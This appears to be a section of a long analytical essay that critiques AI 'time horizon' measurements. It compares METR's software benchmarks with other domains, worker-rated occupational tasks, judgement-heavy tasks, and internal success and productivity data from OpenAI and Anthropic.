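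| Do one difficulty per task and one ability per AI describe the results well? | One agent is better at mathematics, another at using websites |
| Does the annotation mean the same thing for every task, and is it accurate? | "One hour" is a timed attempt for one task and a guess for another |
| Does the annotation predict which tasks an AI can do? | Agents fail short tasks as often as long ones |
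| Do equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability? | Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes less than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours |

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes. They test the last two on METR's software tasks, where human time predicts success well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where their spline is flat. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they complete, so different models mostly struggle with the same tasks. This gives some support for a single difficulty scale within that suite. But we need results from other work to know what a longer software horizon means there.

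### Horizons in mathematics, computer use and driving

For its July 2025 comparison, METR used published scores from nine existing benchmarks and ran almost no new experiments. It found or estimated how long the benchmarks' tasks take people, then fitted the same kind of curve as on its own suite, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, the average on its own suite. The assumed slope greatly affects the estimated horizon when the score is far from 50%. For example, if an agent solves 20% of a set of five-minute tasks, its estimated horizon is about one minute with a slope of 0.6, but about 12 seconds with a slope of 0.3.

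The human times also came from very different places:

| Benchmark | Where the human times came from | Result in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Mostly timed attempts by professionals | Horizon of about 100 minutes, doubling about every 4 months |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | The exam's 180 minutes, divided among 15 questions of assumed difficulty | Similar horizon, doubling about every 3 months |
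| MATH (competition mathematics) | A METR researcher's own times on 28 questions, 24 of which he got right | Similar horizon |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | The same researcher's rough times from practising for job interviews | Similar horizon |
| OSWorld (using a computer by looking at the screen) | Length of recorded demonstrations, increased to allow for human failures | Horizon 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate |
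| Tesla's driving software | Distance between driver interventions, at assumed speeds | Doubling about every 20 months |

METR found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in mathematics, science questions and programming, which doubled every two to six months. Its own suite was therefore not an outlier among tests of this kind. These agents, from early 2025, are long out of date, but comparing fields at a single point in time is still informative.

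Poor data alone is unlikely to explain the large gap for computer use. Even if a different slope made the computer-use horizons five times longer, they would still be 8 to 20 times shorter than the others. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks in which agents can read the page's underlying code, showed a similar gap. An agent could have a horizon of an hour for writing programs but only a minute or two for working in an office application, so a single ability score for both would be badly misleading.

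But a large gap today doesn't have to last. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, which would take less than two years to make up at one doubling every four months. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain the low OSWorld scores. The benchmark's creators found them in more than 75% of the failed attempts they examined, even where the agent had planned the steps correctly. If an agent misses one click in ten, it gets through ten clicks without a miss only about 35% of the time, however well it understands the task. Fixing the clicking could therefore extend the horizon very quickly. METR had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields generally catch up or stagnate.

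The similar growth rates are weaker evidence of a general trend than they seem, because companies can train models on such tasks and, as METR points out, benchmark builders may choose fields where they expect progress soon. The driving data, the only data that didn't come from a benchmark, showed by far the slowest growth. That data isn't a fair test either, because drivers may switch the software on only where they trust it, and Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

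METR also notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that none of the benchmarks tests most of the skills these jobs need.

### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon makes sense only if agents fail more often as tasks get longer. METR therefore excluded any benchmark where, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (a slope below 0.25).

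Tests of video understanding fell below this threshold. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos of under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. Irrelevant footage doesn't seem to explain why length had so little effect. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by about 0.9 percentage points, and the data was compatible with no effect.

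These results relate success to the length of the video, not to the time a person needs to answer the question. A person can skip to the right scene, so a question about a one-hour video may take two minutes. METR thinks measured human times might predict success better, but it found no data on them.

A job's price can be an equally poor guide to whether an AI agent can do it, even for software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relationship between what a job paid and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates do not fall as projects get longer.

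METR's explanation is that length makes a task harder when it adds steps that must all succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 10 steps in a row about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. A longer video gives the agent more to look at, but answering a question about it may still take only two or three steps. METR requires a long task to be a single piece of work, so its suite favors tasks with many steps that must all succeed. This choice of tasks may partly explain why human time predicts success so well on METR's suite.

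### Twelve thousand tasks from ordinary jobs

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested a much wider range of work. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and had GPT-4 pick out tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 such tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example.

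Workers with experience of the job first judged whether each example was realistic and representative, and Mertens and colleagues kept only the examples that met both criteria. The workers also reported how long the task takes a person, and rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a hypothetical manager would see it. A 7 means the manager could use the answer as delivered, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

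Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These figures include small and older models. Among the best models of each period, the share of usable answers on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Task length made little difference. When a task took a person ten times as long, the chance of a usable answer fell by only about 6.6 percentage points, or 0.27 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the slope in METR's data is four times as steep, at 1.08. METR's own average for individual agents is steeper still, at 0.6 per doubling of task length, or about 2 per tenfold increase.

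Mertens and colleagues describe METR's pattern as a crashing wave, in which AI fails nearly all tasks of a given length, then succeeds at nearly all of them a few model generations later. They call the pattern they found a rising tide, because newer models improved on short and long tasks by about the same amount.

Suppose one agent has a horizon of one hour and another has a horizon of 32 hours. With METR's average slope, the second agent would succeed on 95% of one-hour tasks, compared with 50% for the first. With the shallower slope from the worker ratings, the second agent would succeed on 60%, so a 32-fold difference in horizon would mean only a modest difference in how much work the agents can do.

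Nguyen and Fithian's fourth question is meant to identify cases like this. The slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is about 0.08 per doubling, a third of METR's minimum of 0.25. Mertens and colleagues also fitted curves to individual models and found that, with few exceptions, these were not systematically steeper. METR's rule therefore excludes calculating a time horizon from this data.

### The same doubling time, much slower progress

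Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is similar to METR's fastest estimates. They warn, however, that a nearly flat curve of success rate against task length produces short doubling times even when models hardly improve, so the similarity may not confirm METR's estimates.

Comparing the two doubling times directly would be misleading. On the ordinary work tasks, a doubling every 2.7 months is about 4.4 doublings a year. Each doubling adds 0.08 to the log-odds of success, for a yearly gain of about 0.36. On METR's suite, a doubling every four months gives a yearly gain of about 1.8. On tasks where a model succeeds half the time, a year at the first rate would raise its success to 59%, and a year at the second would raise it to 86%. Measured in log-odds, progress was therefore about five times slower on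 the ordinary work tasks, even though the doubling time was shorter. With METR's slope, the same yearly gain would have given a doubling time of about 20 months.

This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and METR's agents could use tools and correct their mistakes. Still, it's a good reason not to infer from matching doubling times that AI is improving at the same rate on software and other work. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates. They project that if these keep rising as they did until late 2025, the best models will give usable answers to between 88% and 97% of such tasks by 2030, though they consider this projection to be on the fast side.

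### How far can workers' ratings be trusted?

The main advantage of the study by Mertens and colleagues is its breadth. It covers nearly all US occupations, while GDPval covers 44 and METR's suite covers three technical fields. Its raters also judged whether an employer could use the answer, which is closer to what most people want to know than whether the answer passes an automated check.

But the tests cover only the part of each job that fits into a written exchange. Every example had to include all the information needed. The models could not open files, use other software or ask questions, and Mertens and colleagues told them to write no more than 700 words. This explains how installation, maintenance and repair could have the highest success rate of any job family, at 69%, while legal work had the lowest, at just under 50%. The 69% covers tasks such as writing instructions or reports,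 not physical repairs.

The human times are also less reliable than METR's. Nobody timed the work, and the same person estimated the time and rated the answer. Random errors in the times make any curve look flatter, because some short tasks are labelled as long ones and vice versa. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's slope. That seems too large an error for people describing their own jobs, although smaller errors could explain part of the difference.

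Errors in the ratings flatten the curve too. Random mistakes would have to affect more than a third of verdicts to make a slope look four times flatter than it is. A bias that grows with task length would do it more easily. Suppose 60% of answers to one-hour tasks are actually usable, and METR's pooled slope of 1.08 holds. Then about 34% of answers to ten-hour tasks would be usable. If raters accepted about 30% of the bad answers to ten-hour tasks and none of the bad answers to one-hour tasks, they would report 53% for the ten-hour tasks, which fits the flat curve. This is plausible because a worker can read 600 words in a few minutes, but finding the error in an analysis that takes a day may mean redoing much of it.

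Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.29 per tenfold increase, almost the same as the overall figure, so the difference between software and other work doesn't explain the flat curve. Very short tasks don't explain it either, since METR's data still gave a slope of 0.99 after Mertens and colleagues removed them. The researchers think the main reason may be that METR's tasks have more definite right answers. Another possible reason is that writing one text answer involves fewer steps that can go wrong than getting a program to run.

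Task length probably matters less for short written answers than for the kind of work METR tests. The size of the difference and the 60% success rate are both uncertain, because nobody checked how many of the answers that workers found usable were correct. Timing people on a few hundred of the tasks and having experts check the answers line by line would show how much of the curve's flatness comes from the ratings.

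### Messy tasks and Witkin's objection

METR has also looked for differences within its own suite. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are features common in real work and rare in benchmarks, such as a limited resource, a novel task, or an environment that changes while the agent is working. By these standards, moving a shop's database while customers keep placing orders would be messier than writing a script to convert a fixed set of files.

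Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. This fits the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read, in which agents struggled when they got no clear feedback on whether their work was right and when they had to look for information that nobody had given them.

Yet success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If a messy task is as hard as a clean one that takes three times as long, agents would reach any given time horizon on messy tasks 1.6 doublings later than on clean ones. That is a delay of about 11 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about six months if it doubles every four.

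This study can't rule out that agents have more trouble with much messier work. Every task was self-contained enough for METR to include and clear enough for a program to score, so the "messier" tasks are messy only compared with the rest of the suite. Even if agents do only slightly worse on those tasks, we don't know how they would do on a project whose managers disagree about its purpose.

Witkin says the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, partly because its tasks are unrealistic, though he credits METR with being open about this.

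METR agrees with much of this. On its methods page, it says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It defends its measure by pointing out that the trend looks similar on messier tasks and on other benchmarks. In its July 2025 study, however, METR said it doesn't know whether real tasks are harder than benchmark tasks by a constant factor or whether agents are also improving on them more slowly. A constant factor would only delay capable agents by some months or years, while slower improvement would keep widening the gap between benchmarks and real work.

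Witkin's premise is right, but "almost nothing" is too strong. If the best agents still failed at self-contained, clearly specified one-hour tasks, critics could fairly cite this as evidence that AI won't replace programmers soon, since an agent that can't fix a bug under ideal conditions is unlikely to fix it in a company's messy code. Success therefore has to be at least some evidence that AI will replace them. How much depends on how often agents that succeed on the tidy version of a task also succeed on the real one. METR's suite can't measure that rate, and without it nobody can use a 12-hour horizon to forecast what will happen to jobs.

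### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November 2026 update tries to directly test some of the work that timed software tasks leave out. According to Newsroom America, its judgement tasks are relevant to automating AI research and include designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR compared the models with people on the scoring task.

METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America also reports that METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year ago as "clearly below the bar".

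These two statements are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation can be competent enough to pass without being one that METR's researchers would want to use. If so, models have improved noticeably without yet producing anything useful, and a score that counts only useful evaluations would have stayed at zero throughout. The summaries also differ in emphasis from METR's own. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) put the models' lag on judgement-heavy tasks in its headline, while Kinniment and colleagues chose a title about capabilities that are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Both can be true, but someone who read only the headline would miss that models have also improved on the judgement-heavy tasks.

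Newsroom America does not report how many evaluations the models designed, how many people scored them, or whether the scorers knew that a model had written them. If METR's researchers saw ten evaluations and found none useful, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 26%, compared with about 3% if they saw 100 and found none useful.

The zero would also be easier to interpret alongside a human result. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written code they reviewed for their own projects. Researchers are probably at least as choosy about new evaluations, because a good one needs an original idea as well as competent work. If METR's staff would also call most evaluations by junior colleagues useless, the zero would show that the task is very hard, not that people are much better at it than models.

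The philosophy task does have a human comparison. It may resemble a task that METR (2026) used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Once the ratings exist, a program can easily score a task like this by comparing the model's verdicts with them. But the ratings are human judgements. A model that disagrees with them may have missed a flaw in the argument, or it may weigh the flaws differently from the raters. Comparing the model with people who didn't supply the ratings helps, because how often those people disagree with the ratings shows how much agreement one can reasonably expect.

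Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, partly because a suite needs many tasks with results between total failure and total success, and people have to read every attempt. Scorers may also raise their standards as models improve, so "borderline above the bar" could change meaning from year to year. Keeping a set of old attempts and scoring them mixed in with new ones would reveal such a shift.

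## Do the scores match results in real workplaces?

To find out how often agents that succeed on tidy tasks also succeed on ordinary ones, researchers need records of work that somebody wanted done anyway. In 2026, AI companies began publishing such records about their own staff. These companies are unusual workplaces because their employees know the agents well, spend heavily on them and mostly write software, though their research is also harder than most office work.

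### OpenAI's record of its own research

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how often coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
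| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the inference and serving code that runs finished models. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* uses broader categories and gives rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

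In September, OpenAI sorted these tasks by the estimated time a human would take, but nobody timed people doing them. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that itself works as an agent, judged whether each task had succeeded. Human time is an odd measure of difficulty for some of this work, because a person can spend four hours monitoring a training run and do little except wait.

A classifier can also pass work that later turns out to be faulty. TechRadar mentions that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. METR found the same problem when maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests, but here the judge is a model and the public can't inspect the work.

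OpenAI's September success rates left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and 46% of the others succeeded, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The September rates also counted tasks in which a researcher had stepped in to help. This happened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI has since updated its method, so the two reports may not be directly comparable.

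OpenAI warned that the rise from March to October may also partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose agents keep succeeding at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of inference coding jobs. If researchers go from delegating equal numbers of both to delegating three monitoring jobs for every coding job, the average success rate rises from 52% to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

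According to OpenAI's September data, agent use grew notably between January and August for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. That shift could raise the average success rate even if the agents didn't improve. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If tasks of a given length also became harder, the success rates would understate how much the agents improved. The published averages aren't enough to tell which effect was larger. Comparing success on the same kind of task from month to month would help.

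### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such data show benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. He combines OpenAI's figures with a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He finds an 80% success horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 80% horizons he extrapolates from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

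Multiplying back gives benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. Both figures come from the rule of thumb that converts scores on Epoch's index into hours, not from METR's measurements, but this extrapolation accounts for only a small part of the gap. If the agents at OpenAI and Google were no better than Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon is about four hours, the gaps would still be 15-fold and 27-fold.

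A larger part of the gap could come from whose time is being estimated. METR's scale uses a newcomer's time, which was roughly 5 to 18 times the maintainer's on METR's own repository issues. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers working on code they know, its 16 minutes would correspond to between 80 minutes and five hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam cites an estimate that the difference is up to tenfold, and a tenfold difference would leave a gap of about threefold. But OpenAI describes the times only as what "a human" would take, and if that already means a newcomer, the correction doesn't apply.

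The choice of 80% matters as well. OpenAI's two published success rates are enough for a rough calculation of both horizons, using METR's type of curve and placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes matches Naam's figure, but partly by luck, because the calculation extends a line from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes.

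At a 50% success rate, the gap between benchmarks and work is smaller but still large. The Information reported secondhand that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. If "can finish" means half the time, the benchmark horizon would be roughly 18 times OpenAI's internal one.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. In the rough calculation, the 80% horizon also hardly grew. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's recent rate of about every four months. So the same data can show slow or fast progress, depending on the success rate chosen.

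The two horizons behave so differently partly because some failures at work have nothing to do with a task's length. A researcher may give an ambiguous instruction, or a tool the agent needs may be broken. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours on clean tasks, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. Its 80% horizon is then about 97 minutes. If 15% of requests are impossible to complete for such reasons, the 50% horizon falls to 5.3 hours, but the 80% horizon falls to about 20 minutes.

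Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures and says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't much affect his conclusions. The example suggests that this uncertainty could change the size of the gap a lot. One could also argue for making no adjustment, because ambiguous requests are part of ordinary work and a good colleague would ask what the person meant.

METR would probably not dispute the gap. Naam acknowledges that both METR and the forecasters he criticizes expected benchmark tasks to differ from real ones. His comparison is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a nine-hour benchmark horizon can handle nine hours of real work. It is weaker evidence that agents are improving slowly at real work, because that conclusion depends on an 80% horizon that small changes in the data can shift by half.

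### Why ten-minute tasks remain undone

In 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why agents don't do all the tasks that take people ten minutes if they can do many that take an hour. Its example was email. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and models write reasonable ones much faster than people do, yet people still write most of their own.

Part of Epoch's answer is that time horizons differ between fields and get much shorter when a task has to succeed nearly every time. The other part is that agents lack context. To reply to an email about a job, an agent has to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it has to know what was discussed. It's easy to give an agent access to a calendar, but giving it access to what people said in meetings means regularly recording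 them, which raises privacy and security problems and which many people wouldn't want.

Tasks at work also depend on one another. Epoch considers it absurd to conclude that an AI could do every job because it can do every one-second task, even though any job can in principle be split into one-second steps. Its reasons are that each step depends on what happened in the others and that it becomes hard to tell which step caused a failure. A suite of self-contained tasks avoids this problem because its builders have already separated each task from the rest of the job and written down what the agent needs to know.

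That preparation can take more time than it saves on a short task. Suppose an email takes ten minutes to write. Explaining the context to an agent takes four minutes, checking the draft takes three, and the person has to rewrite one draft in five from scratch. The average is then 4 + 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 9 minutes, so the agent saves only one minute. A four-hour analysis might need ten minutes of explanation and an hour of checking, and the agent might fail half the time. The average is then 10 + 60 + 0.5 × 240 = 190 minutes, which saves 50 minutes. An agent can therefore save more time on a long task that it often fails than on a short one that it usually gets right.

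Another explanation is that people underuse AI. Epoch considers this possible but cites a survey in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools were "not helpful, required or used for their work", while 14% said they didn't understand how to use them. This only weakly supports Epoch's view, because the first answer covers both people who found the tools useless and people whose employers never introduced them.

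Epoch's argument rests on what agents lack, so it could become outdated as companies connect them to mail, chat and internal documents. But OpenAI's agents work inside the company's own systems and still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Access to files evidently doesn't prevent every failure, although OpenAI's averages don't show how many failures came from missing context.

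### Do people finish sooner with AI?

An agent may save a person time even if it can't finish a task alone, or waste time if it finishes most of the task but the result needs a lot of repair. METR measured how AI affects working time in a randomized trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

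That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, reports that newer data suggest a material speedup from more recent models. It also warns that the trial's design has become unreliable because many developers don't want to work without AI.

Some developers declined to take part in the follow-up study, and others withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up. If 100 tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI cuts half of them to 30 minutes, the total time falls by 25%. But if developers withhold 30 of the 50 tasks that AI speeds up, the measured reduction on the remaining 70 is only 14%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was larger than its raw data suggest.

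Developers also began running agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes from start to finish no longer shows how much work a person gets done. Suppose three tasks would take an hour each without AI, and a developer using agents works on all three at once and finishes them in 90 minutes. Each task took 50% longer, but the developer did three hours' work in an hour and a half. According to Infobae, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had four or more agents running at once at peak times in October.

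METR has been looking at alternatives, including automatic analysis of coding agents' transcripts, which is close to what OpenAI did with its classifier. This approach doesn't require anyone to give up AI for the study. But there is no matching set of tasks done without AI, so researchers have to estimate how long each task would have taken without it, and they lose the main strength of a randomized trial.

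### Asking the people who use it

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power. Infobae describes another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

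These answers show that researchers value the agents highly, but not how much faster research goes, and no respondent actually had to give up any colleagues. People can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. After finishing their tasks, the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them slower.

Anthropic staff who answered informal Slack polls estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, for example when everyone is waiting for the same computers. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticized a more formal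 survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

Changes in people's behavior can be more informative than their own reports. OpenAI found that its researchers posted fewer requests in one of its main internal technical support channels and, as far as it could tell, weren't taking them to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents now answer questions that colleagues used to answer. The decline is consistent with the 72% success rate for technical questions, but it doesn't show whether the agents' answers were right.

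### What METR could measure at Anthropic

METR also had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The main published measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving on "well-specified tasks" at about twice their earlier rate, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

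The ratio depends on the choice of models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The ratio also depends on the earlier rate of progress, which METR thinks may have been unusually slow. If that rate had been a quarter higher, the same recent progress would give a ratio of about 1.5.

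A company can also improve quickly because it started behind. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to catching up with the leading models. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for leading models in Epoch's data. That is only 17% faster, so Anthropic's ratio of 1.9 shouldn't be applied to the whole industry, though TechRadar rightly cautions that the two indexes use different benchmarks.

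Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledging that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

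METR was allowed to disclose where its findings depended on redacted information, which is more than a company's own report usually offers. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see that evidence have to rely on METR's judgement about which interpretation is right, or use the index instead.

The index measures how fast models improve on benchmarks, and METR warns that it may overstate the real improvement because most of those benchmarks have answers that are easy to verify. It doesn't measure how much of anyone's job an agent can do, including jobs at Anthropic, where METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Work such as negotiating a contract or deciding which research to fund mostly lacks clear specifications and quick checks. A company's models could improve twice as fast on well-specified tasks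 while improving no faster than before at that kind of work.
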